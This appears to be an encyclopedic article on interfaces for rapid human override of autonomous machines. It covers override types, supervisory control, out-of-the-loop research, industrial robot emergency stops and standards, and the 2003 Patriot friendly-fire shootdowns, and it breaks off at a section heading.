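# Operator interfaces for rapid human override of autonomous systems

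## What a human override is and how long it takes

An override is a human action that stops, blocks, redirects or takes over a machine acting on its own. Pressing the red button on an escalator is an override, and so is braking while a car's cruise control holds the speed. The operator interface consists of the displays and alarms the operator uses to monitor the machine, and the buttons, pedals or menus they use to control it. The crew of a slow chemical plant may have half an hour to find out why a temperature is slowly rising, but operators of cars, aircraft, weapons and trading software may have only seconds to act. An interface that works well enough for slow problems may be useless in that time.

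Whether an override works depends on how much time there is, who or what notices the problem, what the override does to the machine, and what state the machine is left in.

### Four kinds of override

A stop ends the machine's activity. When a child's shoelace catches in an escalator, a bystander hits the button and the steps halt.

A veto blocks one action that the machine has announced, and the operator usually has a limited time to use it. For example, a computer with an update to install shows a countdown and restarts when it ends unless the user clicks "later". Clicking "later" stops only the restart, and everything else on the computer carries on as before.

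A redirect gives the machine a new goal or limit and leaves the machine to carry that out. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can use a phone to send it from the bedroom to the kitchen without steering it there.

In a takeover, the human controls the machine directly from then on. For example, a driver who brakes while cruise control is on has to control the car's speed themselves afterward.

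These actions require very different levels of knowledge and skill. To press a stop button, a person needs to know only that something is wrong. To veto, they need an opinion about a single action, and to redirect the machine, they need a better idea of what it should be doing. To take over, they need an up-to-date picture of the machine and its surroundings as well as the skill to control it, which is why so much of the research on overrides is about takeovers. Stopping is the easiest, but it helps only if the machine can safely halt where it is.

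### From steering to supervising

Human override becomes relevant once a computer steers a machine, because a hand-operated machine does only what its operator makes it do. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, gave the standard account of this change, which he called supervisory control. The operator sets goals for the automation, watches it and steps in when needed, but does not steer it continuously.

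*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, traces the idea to space flight. Signals to and from a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so a controller steering from the ground would be reacting to out-of-date information. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and a computer on board handle the moment-to-moment control. The same division suits nearby machines that are too fast or too numerous for one person to steer.

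In Sheridan's general scheme, two computers connect the operator to the process being controlled. One takes the operator's commands, presents information and helps with decisions, while the other runs the process. Operators do not normally deal with the second computer, and they learn about the process largely through displays. If a display leaves something out, the operator may have no other way to find it.

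Sheridan gave the supervisor five roles: planning the work, teaching the computer how to do it, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*). Overriding is part of intervening. In Hawley and colleagues' version of these roles, intervening covers both giving new instructions (the redirect) and taking direct control (the takeover). Chen and colleagues add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the operator planned the work and instructed the computer beforehand. Good preparation can therefore prevent much of the emergency work.

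Supervision also lets one person manage several machines. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) reports interviews with 27 specialists in unmanned systems about the US military's plan to turn operators of single vehicles into managers of many. Such a manager watches the goals and status of whole missions, and has to find the vehicle in trouble before any override can begin. Cook and Smallman point out that even as the vehicles improve vastly, their supervisors will have the same narrow attention and limited memory as today's operators. That limits fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise without performance falling.

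### Consent and veto

The best-known scale of how much say a supervisor has over each action comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines. The scale's ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. The important step for overrides is from level five, where the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the operator approves, to level six, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

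Levels five and six can look almost identical on a screen, with a message, a proposed action and a button. If the operator doesn't respond because they are looking elsewhere, have fainted or have lost the connection, the system does not act at level five but does at level six. Withholding consent at level five is not strictly an override, because the machine is not yet acting on its own.

Which arrangement is better depends on which mistake does more harm. Hawley and colleagues give the launch of nuclear missiles as an example of a decision that no computer should make without human consent. But a collision-avoidance system that waits for permission may get it too late to prevent the collision. If designers choose a veto, the window has to be long enough for a person to notice the message, understand it, decide and respond. Ten seconds is ample for postponing a restart but probably too short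 for checking an unfamiliar diagnosis.

Requiring consent also has a weakness, because people approve things without checking them. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid usually identified faults correctly but was occasionally wrong. About half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. An approval button can therefore slow a machine down without ensuring that anyone checks what they are approving.

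### Where the seconds go

The time budget of an override runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which an override can still prevent harm. In that time the operator has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The command then has to reach the machine, and the machine has to respond with enough time or room left to reach a safe state.

Noticing and understanding are parts of what psychologists call situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues quote the engineer Mica Endsley, who defines it as perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. Operators can fail at any of these. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew were absorbed by a red light in the cockpit.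 They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was slowly descending, and it crashed in clear weather.

The pilots of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 probably saw the right number but misunderstood it. According to SA Technologies, a consultancy on situation awareness, they may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Gouraud and colleagues explain that the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display.

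To see how the steps add up, suppose a remote operator is watching a vehicle drive itself at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears in its path. The brakes slow the vehicle at 6 m/s². The times in this example are round figures for illustration, and real people's times vary widely around them.

| Step | Time | Distance | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1.0 s | 20 m | Interface: alarms, layout of displays |
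| Understanding and deciding | 1.5 s | 30 m | Interface: relevant information, few options |
| Acting | 0.5 s | 10 m | Interface: a control within reach |
| Link delay | 0.25 s | 5 m | Network |
| Machine response | 0.2 s | 4 m | Vehicle's software and brakes |
| Braking to a standstill | 3.3 s | 33 m | Lower speed, tyres, road surface |

The vehicle travels 69 m before it starts to brake. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 400/12, or about 33 m. The whole override takes 6.8 s, and the vehicle travels 102 m in that time.

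If the obstacle is 80 m ahead, braking takes 33 m and leaves 47 m, or about 2.3 s at full speed. The link and the machine take 0.45 s, so the operator has 1.9 s to press the button after the first sign. The operator in the example needs 3.0 s, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s, having lost less than a fifth of its speed.

A better interface can shorten those 3.0 s, but not the 0.45 s or the braking distance. An alarm that directs the operator to the right vehicle helps them notice the problem sooner. If the display draws the vehicle's intended path across the obstacle, the operator has less to work out, and a single button under the hand is quicker to use than a menu. If such changes halved the human time to 1.5 s, the vehicle would stop after 72 m, with 8 m to spare.

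The vehicle's speed has a larger effect than any of this. The distance covered during the delays grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with its square. At 10 m/s, the same slow operator with the same poor interface stops the vehicle in 43 m. Where designers can foresee trouble, such as at road works or a school gate, slowing the vehicle in advance may reduce the stopping distance more than helping the operator respond faster.

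Latency, the delay in carrying information or commands over the link, means that the operator sees an old picture and the command arrives late. (The 0.25 s link delay in the example covers both directions.) An interface cannot remove latency but can sometimes compensate for it. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" over the slow video or sonar picture from a submersible, so that the operator could steer by the craft's predicted position. In simulations, people using the predictor achieved good control under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. A predictor is only as good as its forecast, and it cannot show an obstacle that the sensors have not yet reported.

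Designers also cannot assume that the machine will respond to an override. In 1994, the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 were trying to land at Nagoya while the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning a landing. In that mode, the pilots' controls did not override the autopilot. The conflicting commands led to a stall, and the plane crashed. Engineers later reprogrammed that type of autopilot so that it would always respond to a manual override.

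### Bainbridge's ironies

The human times in the worked example assume an alert operator who already knows roughly what the vehicle is doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons to doubt that such an operator will be there. The paper deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

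She argues that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate what they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which little support may exist. These include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

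Knowledge of the current state of the process fades too, which affects the time budget. People who run a plant by hand gradually build up a set of predictions and half-made decisions about it. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic system immediately has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information.

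Citing vigilance experiments that go back to 1950, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect abnormalities, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

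Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never tires. A firm installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors in less time than a human can, no human can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The objection is strongest when a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late, and weaker when the bad outcome is easy to see. For example, a remote operator can see that a vehicle is heading for a wall without auditing its reasoning.

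Bainbridge saw a place for automation, but among other things she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft steady with the rudder, so the pilot didn't know about the problem until the autopilot itself failed. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

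She also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they hardly ever need a human to step in. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea to the human factors profession itself, arguing that its usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also worsen the problems they are supposed to solve.

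### The out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of that argument experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch automation instead of doing the task themselves. Participants worked on a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and had varying amounts of control. Then the expert system failed, and they had to make the decisions without it.

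Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing of information. On this view, people can lose awareness even while they keep watching, because they can read off a machine's decision without understanding the situation as they would need to if they made the decision themselves. The delay was in deciding, so a louder alarm alone would not remove it.

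Kaber and Endsley describe a follow-up in which thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten different divisions of labour between student and computer. In some trials the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student worked by hand for a minute. While the automation worked, students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. The fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reports that people coped better with failures when they still had a part in carrying out the actions. Giving the computer all of the execution can therefore improve performance in normal running but make failures harder to handle. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* quotes a review of such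 studies by Onnasch and colleagues, who likewise suggest that failures do more harm when more is automated.

Ten-minute trials with moving boxes are very different from a night shift in a control room, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. Another experiment, by Parasuraman and colleagues and summarised by Gouraud and colleagues, suggests that dull monitoring is only part of the explanation. People with no pilot training used a simplified flight simulator. They detected more than 70 per cent of the failures when they monitored the engine status themselves, but caught substantially fewer of the automation's failures when it did the monitoring while they steered and managed fuel by hand. The decline did not appear when supervising the automation was their only task. They apparently missed failures because their attention had gone to their other work, which an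 operator with several machines always has.

The phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people use such terms, distinguishes an information loop, through which a person knows what is going on, from a control loop, through which the person's actions change what the machine does. Endsley and Kiris were writing mainly about information. An override needs both, but a system can give its operator a clear view without an effective control, or a control without the information needed to know when to use it.

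### Why "off" is not always safe

An override is complete when the machine reaches a safe state, the condition it goes to when someone stops it or its link fails. For an escalator, this means standing still. Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She contrasts this with an aircraft in flight, which cannot be switched off, so the crew or the automatic systems have to stabilise it.

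Many machines on the ground have the same difficulty in a milder form. A crane that loses power with a load on the hook needs brakes that grip without power. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling. A car that stops on a level crossing to avoid one danger may be hit by a train. Engineers call the best available final state for a road vehicle a "minimal risk condition", since it may still carry some risk. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually better than stopping in the middle lane, but getting there takes longer, and the vehicle has to be able to drive that far.

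Designers have to choose the safe state in advance. A remotely operated machine must be able to reach that state without the operator, because a stop command sent by radio cannot arrive if the link has failed. The machine needs its own rule for what to do when it loses the signal. A drone, for example, may hover or fly home, but either response can be wrong for the place where the signal is lost.

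How quickly a failure develops determines who can respond to it. Bainbridge thought that if a process can run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. When there is less time, operators can sometimes respond faster with actions they have practised until they need no thought, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If the emergency calls for more separate actions than a person can make in the time, the machine should perform some of them. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. By that standard, the vehicle with an obstacle 80 m ahead, which leaves its remote operator 1.9 s, should be able to brake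 by itself, and the operator should handle problems that develop more slowly.

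## The emergency stop on industrial robots

The red emergency stop button is the simplest override in common use. On an industrial robot it has to work quickly, since an arm moving at 2 m/s covers a metre in half a second. Anyone nearby who notices trouble can press it. The arm then stops and stays where it is, usually with its motors off.

The design rules for emergency stops come from *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 13850. It covers nearly every machine except hand-held or hand-operated machines and those where a stop would not reduce the risk.

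### Designing the button

A single action has to be enough to trigger the stop, because a menu or a confirmation would take time the person may not have. ISO also says that the person should not have to think about the consequences before pressing, so engineers have to establish in advance that stopping will not drop a load or crush someone. This rule can remove much of the 1.5 s that understanding and deciding took in the earlier example of the remotely operated vehicle.

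The button is red, with a yellow background where feasible. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide, explains why ISO advises against text or symbols on the button. A worker who cannot read the label may hesitate, and even one who can probably recognises two colours faster than words. The colours help only if other controls do not use them, and the US standard NFPA 79, as quoted in In Compliance Magazine, reserves red on yellow for emergency stops.

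Many emergency stop buttons have a mushroom-shaped head, which a person can hit with a palm or a gloved fist without aiming carefully. The 2006 edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* also lists wires, ropes, bars and, in some cases, pedals as emergency stop devices. A wire along a conveyor lets someone stop the belt from any point beside it.

Hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 m and 1.7 m above the floor. They should be placed at control stations and wherever else the risk assessment shows they are needed, for example at entrances and loading points. To prevent accidental presses, designers should first try placing the button away from busy routes. A protective collar is a last resort, since it can obstruct someone reaching for the button in a hurry.

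Once pressed, the button latches in place until someone deliberately releases it. If it sprang back, the stop might last only as long as the push, and the arm could move again with a person still beside it. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching compulsory. The switch also needs "direct opening action", which means the push itself forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, because a spring could fail to separate contacts that had welded together.

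The stop overrides every other function in every operating mode, and no start command works while it is active. The pilots at Nagoya had no such priority over their autopilot. Under ISO's rules, however, the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a separate start command. The person at the button may not see everyone inside the fence, and the original danger may still be there, so the machine's instructions must require users to find out why the button was pressed before releasing it. For maintenance by several people, IDEC recommends buttons that each worker can lock down with their own padlock. ISO discourages buttons that are released by a key inserted in the button itself, because a key left in place can injure the hand of the next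 person who hits the button.

### Stop categories

A standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping.

| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control | On | No |

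wenglor's *Stop Category* explains that category 2 is for changes of operating mode, not for danger. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a software fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again.

A category 0 stop takes effect sooner than a category 1 stop but does not always bring the machine to rest sooner. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes a motor in a category 0 stop as coasting to a halt, so a heavy rotating part may keep turning for some time unless a separate brake stops it. Under category 1, the motor itself can do the braking, but the drive has to keep working throughout the stop. Designers choose between the two categories in the risk assessment.

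### Stops that need no press

A person pinned against a fence by a robot may be unable to reach any button. A dead man's switch deals with this by letting the machine run only while someone holds the switch. On many lawnmowers, the switch is a bar on the handle, and the motor stops when the user lets go.

Technicians who program a robot arm often have to stand inside its fence. They carry a portable control called a teach pendant, which has an enabling switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and usually at no more than 250 mm/s. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Starting a movement takes a separate command. The switch does not protect against inattention, since a technician can hold it correctly while looking the wrong way.

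Because a stop command sent by radio may not get through, the transmitter of a wireless emergency stop regularly sends a signal that allows the robot to continue, and the robot stops when that signal fails to arrive. If the signal comes every 50 ms and the robot allows 300 ms of silence, a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers 0.6 m before it starts to brake. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more unnecessary stops when the radio link is poor.

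A stop button on an ordinary computer screen is much less dependable than a hardware stop. Fabian and von Stryk (2023), in *Hector UI*, describe an operator interface for rescue robots whose on-screen emergency stop sends its command over a standard network. They advise using this stop only in non-critical situations because they cannot guarantee that it will trigger. The robots' hardware stops act without waiting for the interface software, but report to it so that the operator can see which ones are active.

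### Why the button is only a supplement

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safeguards. European law, as reproduced by the compliance site Certifico, similarly requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can, then protect people from those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left.

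Robot controllers distinguish emergency stops from protective stops. ManualsLib's *Product manual* for the IRC5, an ABB controller, describes both, and protective stops can be wired to sensors that detect a person's presence. Both may stop the motors in the same way, but a protective stop does not require anyone to notice the danger.

The reason for preferring sensors shows up in the formula that engineers use to place them. ISO 13855, in its 2010 edition, gives the minimum distance between a safeguard and the danger as

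S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement has ended, and C allows for how far the person can reach in before the sensor detects them.

Some light barriers detect a body but may miss an arm. For these, the approach speed K is 1,600 mm/s, a brisk walk, and the added reach C is 850 mm, about an arm's length. If the barrier, controls and robot together take 0.5 s to stop the motion, the minimum distance S is 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm, so the barrier must be at least 1.65 m from the danger.

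Suppose a colleague with a button replaced the barrier and needed the same 3 s as the remote operator in the earlier example. T would rise to about 3.5 s and the distance to about 6.5 m, and few factories have that much room around every robot. Even that distance would be too short, because T has to cover the worst case. Engineers can measure a robot's slowest stop, but a person looking at their phone may not react at all.

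### One button and several robots

Operators can easily tell what an emergency stop button controls when it is next to a single fenced arm. This is harder with mobile robots that share a warehouse, because the robots near any given button keep changing. Fleets are also growing. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the US manufacturer Agility Robotics is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld safety pendant that lets a manager instantly stop a robot.

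ISO uses the term "span of control" for the machinery that a particular emergency stop button stops. By default this is the whole machine, but designers can divide it into separate spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. They have to consider how much of the machinery a person at the button can see and whether that person could recognise a danger there. The span must be identifiable at the button, and pressing the button must not create a hazard in any span.

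For a fixed production line, a small plan beside the button can show the span. For mobile robots, each arrangement has a drawback:

- **A button on each robot** makes it obvious which one will stop, but a person has to get within reach of a moving machine.
- **A button on the wall** can stop every robot in a marked zone, but the system has to know reliably which robots are in it, and one just outside will carry on.
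- **A handheld button** works at a distance, but a bystander cannot tell by looking which robots it is connected to.

A person in a hurry will probably expect the button to stop the robot they are looking at. Stopping too many robots is therefore usually better than stopping too few, unless a robot could cause harm by stopping in the wrong place, such as by blocking a fire exit.

The operator also has to know whether a portable button is working. Someone who grabs a disconnected pendant in an emergency loses seconds before realising that nothing has happened. ISO requires at least one permanently available button on the machine itself and a way to tell active pendants from inactive ones. A pendant's button can light up when it is active, a cover can close over it when it is not, or the factory can provide proper storage for disconnected pendants. These measures don't show which robots have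 stopped, but a lamp on each robot or a list on the pendant could.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most robot arms can safely stand still without power because their brakes hold them in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting its power with a category 0 stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A drone that loses power in flight can also fall on people, and from a greater height.

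Agility Robotics recounts in *Built for the Real World* that the third generation of its humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with it failed, the robot fell. Stopping on loss of signal, which protects people from a wheeled robot, created a new hazard with Digit.

The company then added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled stop before cutting the power, including when Digit loses communication. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the controller's safety functions meet performance level d on a reliability scale from a to e. ISO requires at least level c for an emergency stop.

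A controlled stop takes longer than cutting the power, and the robot may keep moving towards someone until the stop is complete. A controlled stop also needs working legs and balance control. If either has failed, the robot may fall whichever kind of stop the button triggers, and people are then protected only by their distance from it. Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers even after these improvements.

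Agility's next model, Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026 and plans to ship in 2027, is supposed to work without barriers. The company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, gave the commercial reason in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), saying that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Digit 5 uses cameras and AI to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

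Sitting is a sensible safe state because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall. But the AI now does the job of the light barrier, and it is harder to establish how often a vision model will miss a person than how quickly a light beam responds. Agility says developers need to measure these failures and keep checking for them after deployment.

Other robots may need different final states, depending on their task. A robot holding a heavy part, for example, may have to put it down before it stops. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved "exit states" for autonomous robots in advance, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act does not itself cause trouble.

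### Standards and law

The current safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics. Safety requirements*, published in February 2025. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because many of the dangers depend on the tool and workplace that a customer adds. A second part covers integrating the robot with them.

MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a British trade association, points out that neither part deals with the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. An ISO group is writing *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) to fill the gap. It was a working draft by June 2025 and has since become a committee draft, so manufacturers of humanoids still have no finished standard of their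 own. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their sites.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, describes how a vision system that detects people could have come under both this regulation and the EU's AI Act. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex so that the EU can regulate AI in machines mainly through machinery law.

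The Machinery Regulation also has a requirement specifically for autonomous mobile machines. According to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, these machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information about the machine from a distance and stop it safely. The machine's own control system must still carry out its safety functions, even when the supervisor gives the orders, and the machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

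## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Firing at a friendly aircraft will probably kill the people in it, but holding fire when the missile is real may kill the soldiers the crew is protecting. Stopping a launch by mistake is therefore more dangerous than pressing a factory's emergency stop by mistake, which usually interrupts production for only a few minutes.

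A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a command trailer, where soldiers watch the objects the computer has tracked and classified. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes the battery's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator consents. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews can choose a different mode for each type of threat, and in either mode they can abort an interceptor in flight.

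### The RAF Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The Patriot crew's display showed such a missile heading straight for them. They queried it with their "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

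The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land met those criteria. The RAF board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The IFF check failed in both Mode 4, an encrypted code, and Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could read Mode 4 replies, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The RAF board, which had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. Scharre writes that the Patriot could not have seen the Tornado's signal even if the transponder had worked, but the board's evidence is better.

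A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training was in charge of the battery. The battery had no data link to its battalion headquarters, only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. According to Scharre, the lieutenant radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been positioned to detect it.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led a study of the crews' performance after the war, gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the destruction of the jet at three minutes. These figures may measure different intervals, since the last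 includes the interceptor's flight. The difference matters for design because 10 seconds is barely enough time to read the screen, let alone make a radio call, which a minute would allow.

The simplest override would have been to wait. The RAF board judged that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if a real missile had been attacking the battery.

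Both the RAF board and Scharre describe the crew as deciding to fire, which suggests the system was in semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriots' general operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the crew's training.

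### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to make sure someone took a second look before a launch. Scharre reports that they put batteries in semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles and kept the launchers on standby, so batteries could track targets but not fire. Batteries remained in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond.

On 2 April, Patriot operators south of Baghdad saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

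The ballistic missile track on the screen was false, and Hawley attributes it to radar interference. The two interceptors had their own seekers for the last part of the flight, and these locked on to an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. According to Scharre, the jet was answering IFF queries, and the Patriot's radar showed it as an aircraft.

Central Command's investigators gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They concluded that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military software accidents, suggests a way to reconcile the accounts. Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track. If so, the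 second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars had created the error together.

The accounts also differ on what the command centre ordered. The Post reports that it ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a passage from the investigation in which the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", in violation of proper procedures. This passage fits Hawley's version better.

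The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision before firing, but the order to make the launchers ready both removed the safeguard and started the launch. Factory emergency stops avoid this problem by requiring a separate start command after being reset. A similar rule for the Patriot would have made the battery wait for a second order once its launchers were ready. Displaying each battery's firing mode next to the launcher controls might also have warned the tactical director.

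It was still possible to abort the interceptors after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting them, but Hawley considers this hindsight. Navy officials told White's father that the missiles hit less than 10 seconds after the pilot saw them launch. In that time, the director would have had to realise that the battery had fired, doubt the track and give the order to abort. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

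| Override | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding consent | Available, if the battery was in semi-automatic mode | Unavailable in automatic mode |
| Keeping launchers on standby | Not yet the practice | Would have prevented the launch |
| Aborting in flight | Available, but the crew believed they were under attack | Available for a few seconds |

### What two in eleven can show

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Ding and Scharre count three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, because they include a US F-16 whose pilot fired at a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. Nobody was hurt in that incident. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant to overrides because no Patriot crew fired at the F-16.

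Eleven engagements are too few to establish how error-prone the system was. If each were an independent trial with the same chance of error, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The engagements were hardly independent, because the crews had the same equipment and training and fought in the same war. They are also too few to establish whether Patriot crews were worse than other air defence crews, or whether a later quiet period meant that the Army had solved the problem.

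The system looks much more reliable when the shootdowns are compared with the number of coalition flights. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile the Patriots engaged. Two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. A system could therefore leave 99.995 per cent of friendly flights alone, so that its operators almost never saw it make a mistake, and still fire on friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements, or nearly one in five.

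### Hawley's explanation
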